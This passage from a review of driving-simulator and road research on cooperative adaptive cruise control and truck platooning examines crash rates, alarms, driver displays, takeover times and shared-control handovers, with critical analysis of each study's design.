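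The remaining 12 CACC drivers had a working link and no alarm. A car without CACC cut in near the front of the platoon and slowed gently to 55 mph. None of these drivers braked, and none needed to, because the system could handle the slowdown.

### The alarm and the automatic braking

The first experiment could not separate the effect of the alarm from that of the automatic braking. The third separated them, using 112 new participants in four groups of 28. It also corrected the timing error, so the car ahead reached a deceleration of 1 g after one second and its brake lights came on as soon as it began to slow.

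The table combines the results from the Federal Highway Administration with a new calculation of the latest moment to brake. Both times start when the leader brakes. The calculation assumes that the participant's car reaches a deceleration of 8 m/s² instantly.

| Group | Automatic slowing | Alarm | Crashes out of 28 | Average response time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 0.2 g | No | 15 | 2.4 s | 1.8 s |
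| Alarm only | None | Yes | 15 | 1.9 s | 1.4 s |
| Automatic braking only | 0.4 g | No | 14 | 3.0 s | 3.3 s |
| Both | 0.4 g | Yes | 4 | 2.6 s | 3.3 s |

At least half of the drivers crashed in every group except the one with both features. The two features together also seem to have reduced crashes more than their separate effects would predict. A test for this interaction, using the crash counts in the table, gives a p-value of about 0.04.

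The last two columns help explain why. With only an alarm, drivers responded fastest, but their car did not slow until they braked, and the average driver was half a second too late. Automatic braking at 0.4 g gave drivers almost 2 seconds more than the alarm-only group had, but without an alarm they used most of that time. Their average response time of 3.0 seconds was just within the limit, so many of the slower drivers crashed. That average excludes three drivers who never responded. Adding the alarm shortened the average response time by only 0.4 seconds, but that was enough to bring most drivers within the limit.

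If the car could brake at 1 g, each limit would be about 0.4 seconds later and the groups would stay in the same order. In practice, all the limits would be somewhat earlier because braking takes time to build up.

*Driver Performance in a Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control String*, a conference paper on the first and third experiments, concludes that both features seem necessary to reduce crashes. That is probably right for this system and this emergency, but the experiment did not fully separate their effects. The ACC cars slowed automatically at 0.2 g while the alarm-only cars had no automatic braking, so the two groups differed in more than the alarm. The alarm-only drivers responded half a second sooner but had 0.4 seconds less time, which may be why both groups had 15 crashes. Adding an alarm to ordinary ACC might well have prevented some of the ACC group's crashes.

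The experiment also measured how much time drivers had to spare. More than half the alarm-only group crashed, but its average of 0.29 seconds to spare leaves out nine of the group's 15 crashes, because the researchers could not calculate a value for drivers who were braking less hard than the car ahead when they hit it. The group therefore appears to do better on this measure than its crashes suggest.

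Even drivers who heard the alarm took an average of 1.8 seconds to respond after the first beep when the car was not slowing by itself, and 2.5 seconds when it was. The 0.75-second response time that Lucas-Estañ and colleagues assumed looks too short for drivers who have been leaving the braking to a system and may first wait to see whether its braking is enough.

### Did drivers trust the braking too much?

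Surprisingly, drivers with automatic braking but no alarm responded more slowly than drivers with ordinary ACC, who also had no alarm. The Federal Highway Administration suggests that the first group trusted the system too much because they felt the car braking firmly and assumed that would be enough, whereas ACC's gentler braking was easier to recognise as inadequate.

The difference in average times has a simpler explanation than trust, which the experiment did not measure. For the first second, a car with 0.4 g braking slowed exactly as fast as the car ahead, so the gap did not shrink and drivers had no visible sign that the braking was too weak. With ACC, the gap began to shrink almost at once.

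The looming threshold from Markkula and colleagues, a time to collision of about 5 seconds, can be used to test this explanation. In the third experiment, an ACC driver would have reached it about 1.6 seconds after the leader braked, and a driver with 0.4 g braking after 2.2 seconds. This 0.6-second gap equals the difference between the two groups' average response times. Both groups responded about 0.8 seconds after the threshold, so excessive trust is not needed to explain why the group with 0.4 g braking was slower.

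The close match is partly luck, since the threshold is approximate. Drivers could see the brake lights of the car ahead from the start, but neither group responded to them quickly, which suggests some reliance on the system in both groups. The three drivers who never responded are the best evidence for excessive trust, because looming explains a delay but not a complete failure to act. However, they may have been inattentive or frozen in surprise.

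The two explanations suggest different remedies. If drivers trust the braking too much, better training or weaker automatic braking might help. If they cannot see that it is inadequate, they need a signal based on the system's braking limit, which they otherwise have to guess. The results favour the signal, although it could help in either case. Weaker braking would reveal the danger sooner but would remove much of the time that saved drivers in the group with both features.

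### A shorter gap

All the drivers in the third experiment followed at 1.1 seconds. The Federal Highway Administration suggested that people might stay more alert at shorter distances, for example by keeping a foot over the brake. The fourth experiment tested this idea with 98 participants in a simpler simulator that did not move, using CACC gaps of either 0.6 seconds (19 m) or 1.1 seconds. The cars braked automatically at 0.4 g, but no alarm sounded.

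The Federal Highway Administration had usable data for 93 drivers. Of these, 35 of the 44 drivers at the short gap crashed, as did 30 of the 49 at the long gap. The published crash probabilities are 0.82 for the short gap and 0.61 for the long gap. The short-gap probability is slightly higher than the raw share of 80 percent, probably because the statistical model adjusted for unequal numbers of drivers who preferred short and long gaps.

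Drivers at the short gap crashed more often although they braked sooner. They braked an average of 2.77 seconds after the other car entered the lane, compared with 4.88 seconds at the long gap. If the cars ahead braked on the same schedule as in the third experiment, drivers could avoid a crash by braking within about 1.9 seconds of the leader at the short gap and 3.3 seconds at the long gap, so those at the short gap had about 1.4 seconds less to respond.

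The short gap looks even worse if drivers react only to looming, the growth of the leader's image as the gap closes. At a 0.6-second gap, looming reaches the threshold about 1.7 seconds after the leader brakes, which leaves the driver only 0.2 seconds before it is too late to avoid a crash by braking. At a 1.1-second gap, the driver has about 1.1 seconds left. A driver who waits until the danger is obvious will almost certainly crash at the shorter gap unless they can steer clear.

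Drivers at the short gap of 0.6 seconds showed some sign of extra alertness, but it did not last. They were more likely to hold a foot over the brake when the car from the ramp merged in front of them. About 15 minutes later, just before the emergency, only three participants in the whole experiment were doing so.

Some drivers were much slower than the averages suggest, and three never braked. The Federal Highway Administration explains that when the researchers recalculated response times from the start of the leader's braking, they also left out 11 drivers who had not braked within 7.1 seconds. On the third experiment's schedule, a car with a 1.1-second gap would hit the car ahead after about 4.7 seconds if its driver did not intervene. Those 11 drivers must therefore have crashed or steered out of the way before they braked, if they braked at all. These 14 drivers were about one in seven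 of those with usable data.

Without those slow drivers, the average at the long gap was just over 3 seconds, close to that of the third experiment's group with automatic braking and no alarm. The crash rates in these two groups were also similar, at 61 and 50 percent, even though the simulators were quite different. This replication within the same research programme suggests that high crash rates without an alarm were not peculiar to one simulator.

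The fourth experiment also tested whether people who like to follow closely are better at it. Before using CACC, participants drove manually at the shortest gap they would choose, and the researchers split them into two groups at 0.91 seconds. Preference had no significant effect on crashes or on how soon drivers braked. Drivers who preferred short gaps took longer to press the brake pedal fully (2.05 seconds compared with 1.28), but this difference was just short of statistical significance. A driver's comfort at a short gap is therefore poor evidence that the gap is safe for that driver.

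Drivers also did not find the drive harder at the shorter gap. Average workload was 13 out of 100 while cruising and 16 after the car merged, with no significant difference between the gaps. It rose to 55 after the emergency. Drivers at the 0.6-second gap evidently had little sense of how much less time they had to react.

*Preferred Following Distance and Performance in an Emergency Event*, by Balk, Jackson and Philips, reports the same crash figures, but its abstract contradicts the paper's results by stating that collision avoidance did not vary significantly with the assigned gap.

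### How well the results apply to real platoons

Each driver faced only one emergency, because a second would not have been a surprise. The crash rates therefore describe people meeting the danger for the first time, after less than an hour with the system. Practice might lower those rates. In the second experiment, which studied merging, 48 participants left the line of CACC cars and rejoined it four times. The 33 who controlled their own speed while merging had 14 collisions on the first attempt and three or four on each later one. The other 15 had a system that matched their speed to the gap, and none of them collided.

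Drivers can practise merging every day, however, whereas a supervising driver may go years without needing to brake at 1 g. Experience could also make drivers less attentive, though the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulator Study Found That Drivers Directed More Attention to the Road Ahead* (2022) provides some evidence against this. It describes a later four-session study in which drivers looked more at the road once they had experience with CACC, but a commuter would have far more than four sessions in a month.

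The alarm may also have worked better in the simulator than it would on the road. The first time it sounded in the drive, the emergency was real, so drivers had no reason to doubt it. An alarm that sounded whenever the leader braked hard would sometimes be unnecessary, and people tend to respond less readily to alarms that have been wrong before. The simulator's alarm also depended on the radio link and would have sounded later without it.

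The reserved lane removed most other things a driver has to watch, such as traffic changing lanes alongside. On an ordinary motorway, drivers would have more to watch but might also have an empty lane to swerve into. Some results would also be hard to apply to trucks because trucks have weaker brakes.

In the third experiment, every scripted car between the leader and the participant went to full braking 1.1 seconds after the leader did, which made the emergency harsher in one way. Real drivers in those cars would probably have taken 2 or 3 seconds, like the participants, and some would have crashed. The script is more realistic for a platoon in which the cars ahead are automated and can all brake fully within about a second. It also fairly models an automated leader that brakes hard for something the following driver cannot see, but participants had no reason to think the leader was driverless.

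The experiments never combined the two most serious problems, hard braking and a lost communication link. Drivers who lost the link faced only mild braking. Hager and colleagues combined them in 2026, with an automated leader.

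## The experiment with an automated lead vehicle, and what driver displays can do

Hager and colleagues tested whether an on-board display would help drivers supervise the car. Fifty people, with an average age of 33, took part in a simulator on a moving platform at Johannes Kepler University Linz. In the experiment, the radio link failed at the moment an automated leader 10 m ahead braked.

### Set-up and results

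Each trial took place on a straight stretch of simulated motorway, with the two cars linked from the start. The leader, which represented a Level 4 vehicle, accelerated to 80 km/h, and the participant's car followed automatically 10 m behind. At a random point the leader braked at 2, 4 or 6 m/s² and the simulator cut the link. Hager and colleagues write that this allowed participants to take control, which implies that the participant's car did not brake any further by itself. Participants could also brake, accelerate or steer at any time before that, to prevent a crash or to get a distance they preferred.

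Each participant drove six trials, one with the display and one without it at each of three braking strengths. The display used words and a link symbol to show whether the cars were connected, and it gave the distance to the leader in metres. It also sounded an alarm when the distance fell below a preset threshold, so the experiment tested the display and the alarm together.

| Leader braked at | Crashes with display | Crashes without display | Interventions per trial with display | Interventions per trial without display |
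|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 19 of 49 (38.8%) | 10 of 50 (20.0%) | 1.18 | 1.90 |
| 4 m/s² | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 13 of 48 (27.1%) | 1.13 | 1.73 |
| 6 m/s² | 16 of 49 (32.7%) | 9 of 50 (18.0%) | 1.06 | 1.74 |

The table includes only interventions made before the leader braked, while the link still worked. In the statistical model, which allows for differences between people and for the order of the trials, drivers intervened 80 percent more often without the display (95 percent confidence interval 33 to 145 percent). This was the display's only statistically significant effect.

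Drivers took about 14 percent longer to brake without the display, but the confidence interval runs from 17 percent shorter to 56 percent longer. This interval is too wide to rule out an effect of the display, and at a 10 m gap even a tenth of a second matters.

Crashes were more frequent with the display at every braking strength. Overall, there were 56 crashes in 145 trials with the display and 32 in 148 without it, but this difference was not significant in the model (p = 0.11).

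How hard the leader braked made little difference to the number of crashes. By the braking calculation, a car driver 10 m behind has 2.7 seconds to start braking when the leader brakes at 2 m/s² and only 0.9 seconds at 6 m/s². Yet drivers crashed in a quarter of the trials with the hardest braking and 29 percent of those with the mildest. Some may have steered to avoid the leader, and many were probably no longer 10 m behind when it braked.

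### The order of the trials

Trial order had a clear effect on crashes (p = 0.002) and a smaller one on interventions (p = 0.02). Hager and colleagues acknowledge that trial order was "structurally linked" to whether the display was on, so the effects of practice and the display are hard to separate.

In the published figures, adjusting for trial order changes the comparison a lot. It would have hardly changed it if half the participants had started with the display and half without it. The odds of a crash (trials with a crash divided by trials without one) were 2.3 times as high with the display in the raw counts, but only 1.65 times as high in the model. For interventions, the adjustment widens the difference. The raw average was 59 percent higher without the display, and the model's estimate is 80 percent higher.

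One would expect both changes if the trials with the display mostly came first and people crashed and intervened less with practice. This is an inference, but it would explain at least part of the display's bad crash record.

The non-significant result does not show that the display is harmless. A simple test on the raw counts, ignoring order, gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the result depends heavily on how well the model separates the effect of the display from that of practice. No model can do that well if the two largely coincide. The confidence interval for the adjusted odds runs from 11 percent lower with the display to three times as high. The display's effect is still unknown, and the next experiment should start half its participants in each condition.

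### Calmer supervision, or less of it

Hager and colleagues interpret the fall in interventions as a gain in platoon stability. They are right about the traffic behind, because every unnecessary override disturbs the vehicles that follow. The effect on the driver's own safety could be good or bad. A driver who reads "connected" and "10 m" may leave the system alone after checking that all is well, or may be reading the display instead of watching the car ahead, and the intervention count would be the same either way.

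Interventions may also have protected people. A driver who brakes because 10 m feels too close ends up further back. If the leader then brakes at 4 m/s², a driver 20 m behind has 2.2 seconds to start braking, compared with 1.6 seconds at 10 m. The display could therefore have caused crashes by making drivers content to stay at 10 m, a change the paper counts as the display's benefit.

The display may also have drawn drivers' eyes just as the leader braked, since its status changed to "disconnected" at that moment. Following drivers on the A9 looked at their display a great deal just after decoupling began. In the experiment by de Winter and colleagues, even a 0.4-second loss of view caused many more crashes.

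The researchers could test one explanation by comparing how far back drivers were when the leader braked, since the simulator recorded headway throughout. Testing the other would require an eye tracker.

The alarm probably came too late to make up for any of this, because an alarm triggered by distance cannot sound until the gap has shrunk. If the threshold were 8 m, it would sound 0.8 seconds after the leader began braking at 6 m/s², only 0.1 seconds before the latest moment to brake. The alarm in the Federal Highway Administration's experiments sounded as soon as the car began to slow.

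### Which response times counted

Hager and colleagues analysed response times only for trials in which the participant's car had a headway of at least 2 seconds when the leader began to brake. At 80 km/h, 2 seconds is 44 m, while the platoon's 10 m gap is 0.45 seconds, or about 0.65 if headway includes the length of a car. Taken literally, the rule excludes every trial in which the car was still at its platoon distance, so the response times come only from participants who had already dropped well back.

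The rule may be misprinted. Its stated purpose is to keep only safety-critical events, which would make sense if 2 seconds were the maximum headway. The degrees of freedom in the published test suggest that it included between 145 and 190 of the 293 trials. If the rule is correct as printed, the vehicles were in effect no longer platooning before the emergency in about half the trials or more. If it is a misprint, the test still excluded a third to a half of the trials, either because the headway was long or because the driver never braked.

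Either way, the crash figures probably mix drivers who were 10 m behind with others who were much further back. Drivers who stayed at 10 m may well have crashed more often than the overall rate of 30 percent of trials.

### The task, and an earlier link failure

Despite the Level 3 label, participants had to supervise the car as a Level 2 driver would. When the link failed, they had to brake themselves, and with the display off they got no warning. The experiment is a reasonable test of how a Level 2 driver responds to a sudden failure, but it has little bearing on Level 3.

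The participants also had two advantages that real drivers would not. The leader braked in every trial, so they must have expected it after the first one or two, and they had no time to become sleepy.

In the Federal Highway Administration's study, by contrast, none of the 12 drivers in the communication-failure group crashed. They were about 34 m behind the leader and had plenty of time to brake. In the mildest Linz trials, the leader braked only half as hard but was just 10 m ahead, and 29 of 99 trials ended in a crash. Distance seems to matter more here than how hard the leader brakes.

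The Linz participants never followed a human-driven leader, so the experiment cannot show whether the automation in front affected them. It does reproduce braking that drivers cannot anticipate, which they may also meet behind an automated leader, because the car ahead braked at a random point on a straight road.

### Seeing past the leader

The Linz display showed the state of the link and the size of the gap, both of which change only after trouble has started. A display could instead warn of trouble further ahead.

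Friedrichs, Ostendorp and Lüdtke (2016), in *Supporting Truck Platooning*, compared two visual displays for truck drivers in a simulator. According to Hager and colleagues' summary, the displays increased trust, reduced crashes and helped drivers anticipate hazards. Hager's team object that the simulator had no realistic motion and no sound, so a collision may not have felt urgent. The objection has some merit, but the Federal Highway Administration found fairly similar crash rates in a moving and a fixed simulator, so the lack of motion is a weak reason to dismiss the result. Helping drivers anticipate hazards could be why these displays reduced crashes and the one in Linz apparently did not.

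A see-through view goes further and shows the following driver the road in front of the leader. *Taking Back the Wheel* (Zhang, 2021) gives a fuller account of Zhang and colleagues' simulator experiment with a see-through lead truck. Drivers looked through the windscreen 73 percent of the time behind the see-through truck and 62 percent behind an ordinary one, compared with 85 percent when driving by hand. Behind the ordinary truck, they spent most of the remaining time looking out of the left-hand window. Zhang treats this as a loss of vigilance, though drivers may sometimes have been trying to see something other than the trailer.

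Drivers followed the lead truck at a gap of 0.3 seconds for about five minutes. The system then warned them and returned control to them, and the truck swerved away, revealing a stationary vehicle 200 m from where the warning began. All 22 drivers avoided it. Drivers with the see-through view did not respond sooner than those without it (2.9 seconds on average, compared with 2.7). Among drivers who braked behind the obstacle, those with the view braked less hard, with a peak deceleration of 5.3 m/s² compared with 6.1.

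Zhang suggests that these drivers may have seen the obstacle before the warning and had time to plan a gentler stop. That is plausible, but the event left them room for error. The leader moved out of the way, so the 0.3-second gap never mattered, and 200 m takes 9 seconds to cover at 80 km/h (Zhang gives about 6.5). Zhang had also told the drivers to be attentive. The experiment did not test a leader braking hard in the same lane, which would leave drivers no such margin.

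A road experiment gives a better idea of which information makes drivers quicker. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Followers' Car-Following Behaviors using Rear-Facing eHMIs*, put an LED screen on the back of an SUV. Thirty people drove a car behind it by hand, while a third car drove ahead of the SUV and braked from time to time. The screen was either blank or showed one of four things:

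- **Brake signal:** a car icon that turned red when the car in front of the SUV braked.
- **Distance:** three triangles representing the spacing of the three cars.
- **Headway:** an icon that grew as the SUV got closer to the car in front, with circles marking 2 seconds and 1 second.
- **Video:** a live view from the SUV's windscreen.

The icon or triangle for the first car also turned red in the other three designs when that car braked. Drivers' response times, measured from that moment, were 1.27 seconds shorter with the plain brake signal than with a blank screen, and 0.70 seconds shorter with the distance display or the video. The headway display did not make drivers significantly faster. Gu and colleagues suggest that drivers with this display noticed the braking but waited for the icon to cross one of the circles. All four designs increased the shortest time to collision, the brake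 signal by 61 percent and the others by 23 to 37 percent.

The video also narrowed the area that drivers scanned. A moving picture of the road attracts attention, and a driver watching it closely is not checking the mirrors. That is a drawback for someone who may need to swerve, although the drivers did not report a higher workload.

The participants drove manually at an average headway of 2.2 seconds, and the researchers had explained each design before the drive. We shouldn't expect the same 1.27-second benefit in a platoon, where the system already receives the leader's braking by radio. The ranking of the designs is still informative. The design that displayed the least information worked best, and the one with safety thresholds seems to have encouraged people to wait. An automated leader would have the data to send such a signal, since its own system must detect the traffic ahead and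 decide to brake.

### Comfort and the in-cab view

See-through views also make drivers more comfortable at short gaps, which is not the same as making them safer. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Stability Index for Evaluating Drivers' Psychological Stability*, studied this with 20 truck drivers in a Korean simulator. Each sat in the third truck of a platoon led by a human-driven truck. The researchers combined two bodily signs of stress into one number:

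stability index = percentage change in time between breaths − percentage change in skin conductance

Both changes are relative to the minute before the experiment. Calm people breathe more slowly and sweat less, so a higher index means a calmer driver. Weighting the two percentages equally is more a choice than a finding, but the drivers' own ratings followed the same pattern. The system set gaps from 0.2 to 1.0 seconds. Drivers became markedly less calm at gaps shorter than 0.6 seconds, but increasing the gap beyond that made little difference.

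The drivers then chose their own gap, once with video from the truck ahead on a screen in the cab and once without. The average gap was 0.865 seconds with the video and 0.915 seconds without. The difference was statistically significant but only 1.1 m at the platoon's speed of 80 km/h. Cho and colleagues convert the gaps to metres using a speed of 90 km/h, so their distances are slightly too long. The drivers could not choose a gap longer than 1.0 seconds, which may have hidden a larger effect if some of them wanted more.

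The drivers chose gaps well above 0.6 seconds in both cases, even though the index hardly improved beyond that point. People apparently want more room than measurements of their breathing and skin suggest. If a video makes them accept a shorter gap, they lose some of the time the video might have gained them. The loss here is only a twentieth of a second, but the gain is unknown because the experiment included no emergency braking.

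### What drivers ask for

Drivers have fairly consistent preferences about what a platooning display should contain. In *Design of a Human-Machine Interface for Truck Platooning*, Sadeghian Borojeni, Friedrichs and colleagues (2016) asked what information drivers need in each phase of platooning, when they can see little of the road and have a lot of information to handle. According to Hager and colleagues' summary, drivers cared most about information on their own truck and nearby traffic, such as system status, distance and speed, and less about the platoon as a whole.

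A 2013 simulator study by Zheng and colleagues found much the same. Cho and colleagues report that participants in that study considered control status, speed, and current and target distances essential, and acceleration and fuel economy less important. *PlatoonPal* (2016) describes a road test of an assistance system in three platooning trucks. The drivers liked it and preferred information closely related to the current situation.

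The Linz display followed these preferences closely, showing system status and distance but nothing about the wider platoon. It still did not measurably help drivers in an emergency. Preferences are good evidence of what makes an ordinary trip tolerable, and drivers will probably ignore or switch off a display they dislike. But most drivers have never experienced a platoon failure, so they have little basis for judging what they would need in one.

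### ENSEMBLE's guidelines

The ENSEMBLE project approached displays from the driver's difficulties instead. An appendix by Mascalchi and colleagues contains 17 human factors guidelines, drawn up from earlier research, interviews with platoon drivers and discussions among truck makers. Each one pairs a difficulty with something the system or its makers should do about it. Those most relevant to a supervising driver are:

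| Difficulty | Guideline |
|---|---|
| The truck ahead blocks the view | Inform the driver about current and coming events that may affect the platoon |
| The driver confuses manual driving, ACC and platooning | Communicate the current mode clearly |
| Radio contact weakens or fails | Say which functions are affected and whether the driver must act |
| An object lies partly in the lane | Inform following drivers of changes in speed and distance, and possibly alert them to the danger |
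| Manual steering deteriorates over time | Detect erratic steering and alert the driver |
| Drivers speak different languages | Do not let safety depend on conversation between them |

The last of these suits an automated leader particularly well, because there is nobody in front to talk to. The guideline on objects in the lane may be harder to satisfy. If an automated leader steers around a piece of tyre without slowing, its speed and distance hardly change, and a Level 1 driver 10 m behind has almost no time to see the tyre. The leader would have to send a warning about the object itself.

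The steering alert could also be a problem, because drivers in the 2017 truck simulator study corrected their steering more often when they followed closely. An alert tuned to normal driving might sound repeatedly for drivers who were steering as well as they could with a blocked view.

Mascalchi and colleagues call the catalogue a first version, and its spaces for example solutions are empty. It sets out what drivers should know but leaves open how and when to tell them. Its guideline on lost contact still points to a gap in the display used in Linz, which showed drivers that the link was lost but not that they now had to brake.

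Adding the word "brake" might help, but only if the driver has time to act on it. ENSEMBLE wrote its guidelines for trucks about 1.5 seconds apart. A driver 10 m behind a hard-braking leader would have very little time to notice the message, understand it and move a foot to the pedal.

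## Planned handovers and driving after the platoon

Many handovers from a platoon would be planned. When a truck nears its exit or the end of the approved stretch of road, the system prompts the driver to take over with time to spare. The driver has to notice the prompt, put down anything they are holding, return hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals, and look around. These steps take seconds. Once in control, the driver still has to get used to steering again and widen a gap that was meant for automation. Widening the gap can take minutes.

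### How long truck drivers take

Zhang timed these steps in two experiments in a moving truck simulator at TNO. In the first, 22 professional drivers followed a truck at 80 km/h with a gap of 0.8 seconds, about 18 m. The system steered and kept the gap without supervision, as at Level 4. A script controlled the lead truck, which represented a human-driven truck. After four or eight minutes, a message and a sound prompted the driver to take over. Drivers had no time limit and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they felt ready.

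Each driver took over after watching the road, after using a handheld tablet and after sitting with their eyes closed. Zhang used video recordings to split the takeover time into the time before the driver's hands began to move towards the wheel and the time from then until the driver pressed the button.

| Activity before the request | Until hands began to move | From then until button press | Average total | Range of totals |
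|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 0.8 s | 1.7 s | 2.5 s | 1.8–3.8 s |
| Handheld tablet | 0.9 s | 4.6 s | 5.5 s | 3.6–8.5 s |
| Eyes closed | 1.9 s | 3.5 s | 5.4 s | 2.2–11.3 s |

Overall, drivers took an average of 4.45 seconds to take over, and in 95 percent of trials they did so within 8.5 seconds. Tablet users started moving almost as soon as drivers who were watching the road, but then had to put the tablet away, and two also had to put on or take off their glasses. Some drivers who had been resting had leaned back and needed to adjust their seats first, which brought their average movement time to 5.7 seconds. One driver seemed to have fallen asleep and looked confused for the first few seconds.

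The second experiment used a new group of drivers and a tablet mounted on the centre console. Drivers using the mounted tablet resumed control 2.8 seconds faster than those who had held a tablet, almost entirely because their hands were free. Takeover times averaged 2.99 seconds across all activities but varied more widely than in the first experiment, from 0.9 to 13.3 seconds. In both experiments, the very long times came from drivers who had closed their eyes and apparently dozed off.

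A supervising driver at Level 2 is most like the drivers in the first row of the table, none of whom took more than 4 seconds. Even 4 seconds is probably optimistic, because these drivers had practised the procedure, went through it repeatedly and never waited more than a few minutes for the request. Zhang cites an experiment with car drivers, also without time pressure, in which takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

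Because these times vary so much, a countdown based on the average would be too short for many drivers. It would be safer for the system to keep control until the driver accepts it, and to widen the gap in the meantime, as TNO's virtual tow bar does.

### Why first contact is a poor measure of readiness

Researchers often treat the first touch of the wheel or a pedal as a sign that the driver is ready. It shows that the driver has noticed the request to take over and can reach the controls, but the driver may not yet know what is happening on the road. Zhang cites a study in which people needed up to 20 seconds to understand the traffic in video clips.

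Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, recorded the order in which drivers responded to a request to take over a real car on a test track. An experimenter in the back seat simulated the automation while the 17 participants played a game on a tablet. Most had their hands on the wheel within 2 seconds of the request. But most also looked at the dashboard message before they looked at the road, so they were often still reading when their hands were already on the wheel.

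Participants had to hold two buttons down for 0.6 seconds to take over. After the longer of two automated drives (14 minutes), four of the 17 let go too early and had to try again. Nobody made this mistake after the 4.5-minute drive. Pipkorn and colleagues blame the button design more than tiredness, which seems right, since a short click is enough to switch off most existing cruise controls.

Even a completed takeover does not predict how well someone will drive afterwards. Zhang compared the first group of truck drivers with 18 car drivers who had followed the same procedure at 100 km/h. After using the handheld tablet, car drivers took over in 4.4 seconds on average, about a second sooner than truck drivers. In other trials, the lead vehicle braked at 5 m/s² for two seconds, starting three seconds after the takeover. Car drivers who had been using the tablet were slower to brake than truck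 drivers, taking 1.86 seconds after the brake lights came on, compared with 1.03 seconds.

The two groups drove different vehicles at different speeds, so the comparison does not establish that truck drivers are better at this. It does show that a quick takeover does not guarantee a quick response afterwards. Every driver in both groups avoided a collision, but the event was fairly mild. When the earlier braking calculation is applied to a leader that slows without stopping, it gives truck drivers about 2 seconds to start braking and car drivers nearly 3. In the second truck experiment, one driver who had been resting with closed eyes braked too late and hit the lead truck.

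On the test track, participants showed the opposite combination, needing several seconds to take over but then responding early. They had to steer through a row of cones that the car ahead had been hiding. They started steering slightly earlier after automation than after driving manually throughout, probably because the takeover request came 5 to 7 seconds before the cones became visible. They had also practised the manoeuvre. A warning can evidently make up for a slow takeover if it comes early enough for the driver to take over before the danger appears.

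On public roads, drivers may take over without a request from the system, so response time can't always be measured from a request. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems in ordinary cars, not in platoons. After reviewing the recordings, they kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver continued in the same lane, and excluded those made to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Among takeovers with braking or steering, drivers started to act before the system disengaged in 65.6 percent of cases, so measuring from disengagement would miss the start of most of these responses.

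Wang and Zhou also examined the moments before drivers took over. They fitted a model of human braking to the seconds after takeover, then used it to predict how a person would have approached the vehicle ahead while the system was still driving. Drivers were more likely to disengage the system when the car's approach produced more looming than the model predicted. This fits the idea that people intervene when a system closes in on the vehicle ahead faster than they would.

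If that also holds in a platoon, drivers may intervene during harmless adjustments, because closing at 1 m/s produces more than three times as much looming at 10 m as at 33 m. But the drivers in this dataset had mostly been following at ordinary distances, and people might get used to small movements at close range.

### Steering settles before the gap does

In Zhang's first experiment, truck drivers wandered most within their lane during the first ten seconds after taking over, especially if they had been using the tablet or resting. Their lane keeping and speed steadied within about 20 seconds. Drivers took a similar time to settle in the second experiment, but their previous activity did not significantly affect their lane keeping.

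The gap took much longer to settle. Truck drivers let their vehicles slow gently and waited 5 to 8 seconds, on average, before pressing the accelerator. Their headway grew for about a minute and a half, or about 2 km of driving, before levelling off at around 2.7 seconds. Car drivers pressed the accelerator after 1 to 1.5 seconds, and their headway stopped growing within 20 to 30 seconds.

In these trials, the lead truck braked while the gap was still only about 0.9 seconds. A driver who has just taken over is therefore in a worse position than one who has been driving manually for a while, even if both react equally fast. Widening the gap before the handover would remove most of this difference.

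### Sharing control during the handover

The system could also hand over control gradually. A driver who suddenly takes charge at a very short gap may brake hard to get more room, and the vehicles behind then have to brake too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, propose a controller that softens this by blending the driver's commands with its own:

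acceleration = driver's share × driver's command + machine's share × machine's command

The driver's and the machine's shares of authority add up to one. If the driver has 30 percent of the authority and brakes at 6 m/s² while the machine commands 1 m/s², the car brakes at 2.5 m/s².

The machine chooses its command by treating the handover as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which one player moves first and takes the other's likely reply into account. At each step, the controller works as follows:

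1. **Predict the driver's reply.** A model assumes that the driver wants a wider gap and does not care about keeping the platoon steady. From the current gap and speed difference, it calculates how the driver would respond to any command the machine might give.
2. **Choose a command.** The machine puts that reply into its own equations of motion, together with the planned acceleration of the vehicle ahead, which it receives by radio. It then picks the commands that best keep the two vehicles at the same speed without using more acceleration than necessary.
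3. **Blend.** The system combines the machine's command with what the driver actually does at the pedals.

The handover gradually shifts control from the automated system to the driver. In the simulations, giving the driver full control at once caused hard braking at the start, while a gradual transfer did not.

The platoon remained string stable only while the driver's share of control was below 32.7 percent. Above that, changes in the gap grew from one vehicle to the next, because the modelled driver responds only to the current situation, while the automation has information about what the vehicle ahead is about to do. When the lead vehicle braked hard, the simulated platoon avoided collisions when the driver's share was below 40 percent, but not when drivers had most of the control.

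Every full handover exceeds these limits because it ends with the driver's share at 100 percent. If that share rose evenly over ten seconds, it would exceed 32.7 percent after 3.3 seconds. Wang and colleagues therefore advise keeping it below 30 percent until the gap is wide enough. The method makes the start of the handover smoother, but finishing it safely still requires a wider gap.

Disturbance to the traffic behind is also reported to fall by up to 60 percent, from 100 seconds when humans fully control the platoon to 40 seconds when the machine does. Full machine control involves no takeover, so an actual handover would reduce the disturbance by less than 60 percent.

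Wang and colleagues simulated everything in Matlab, without real drivers, and used the same model for every driver, with no individual preferences. The basic handover test took place behind a vehicle travelling at only 36 km/h. Their measure of "perceived safety" is the range of the vehicles' accelerations, not a rating given by people.

Real people might respond differently to a brake pedal that delivers a third of the braking they ask for. Some would press harder, and others might think the brakes had failed or, like the drivers in George and colleagues' motorcyclist experiment, feel less understood by the car. Shared control could also be dangerous if the driver sees something the machine fails to detect. With a 30 percent share, a driver braking at 8 m/s² while the machine commands no braking would get only 2.4 m/s². A practical version would need to let hard braking override the machine,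 but the controller is meant to soften hard braking. It would have to distinguish a nervous driver from one who has seen a real hazard, and that needs testing with people.

### Following too closely afterwards

Drivers may also keep some habits from the platoon after they leave it. This concern goes back to simulator studies, reviewed by Zhang, that were connected with KONVOI, a German project on truck convoys. In a 2014 study, 19 people followed a car at about 100 km/h. They drove 12 km by hand, then 33 km under automation with a gap of 0.3 seconds (8 m), then another 12 km by hand. A control group of 22 drove by hand throughout.

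After automated driving, average headway fell from 2.7 to 2.1 seconds (75 to 58 m), and each driver's shortest headway fell on average from 1.5 to 1.1 seconds. These are fairly large effects, at 0.87 and 0.76 standard deviations respectively. The averages still left a reasonable margin, but some drivers followed at 0.5 seconds. Headways lengthened again over about 10 km (six minutes), until they matched those at the end of the first manual stretch.

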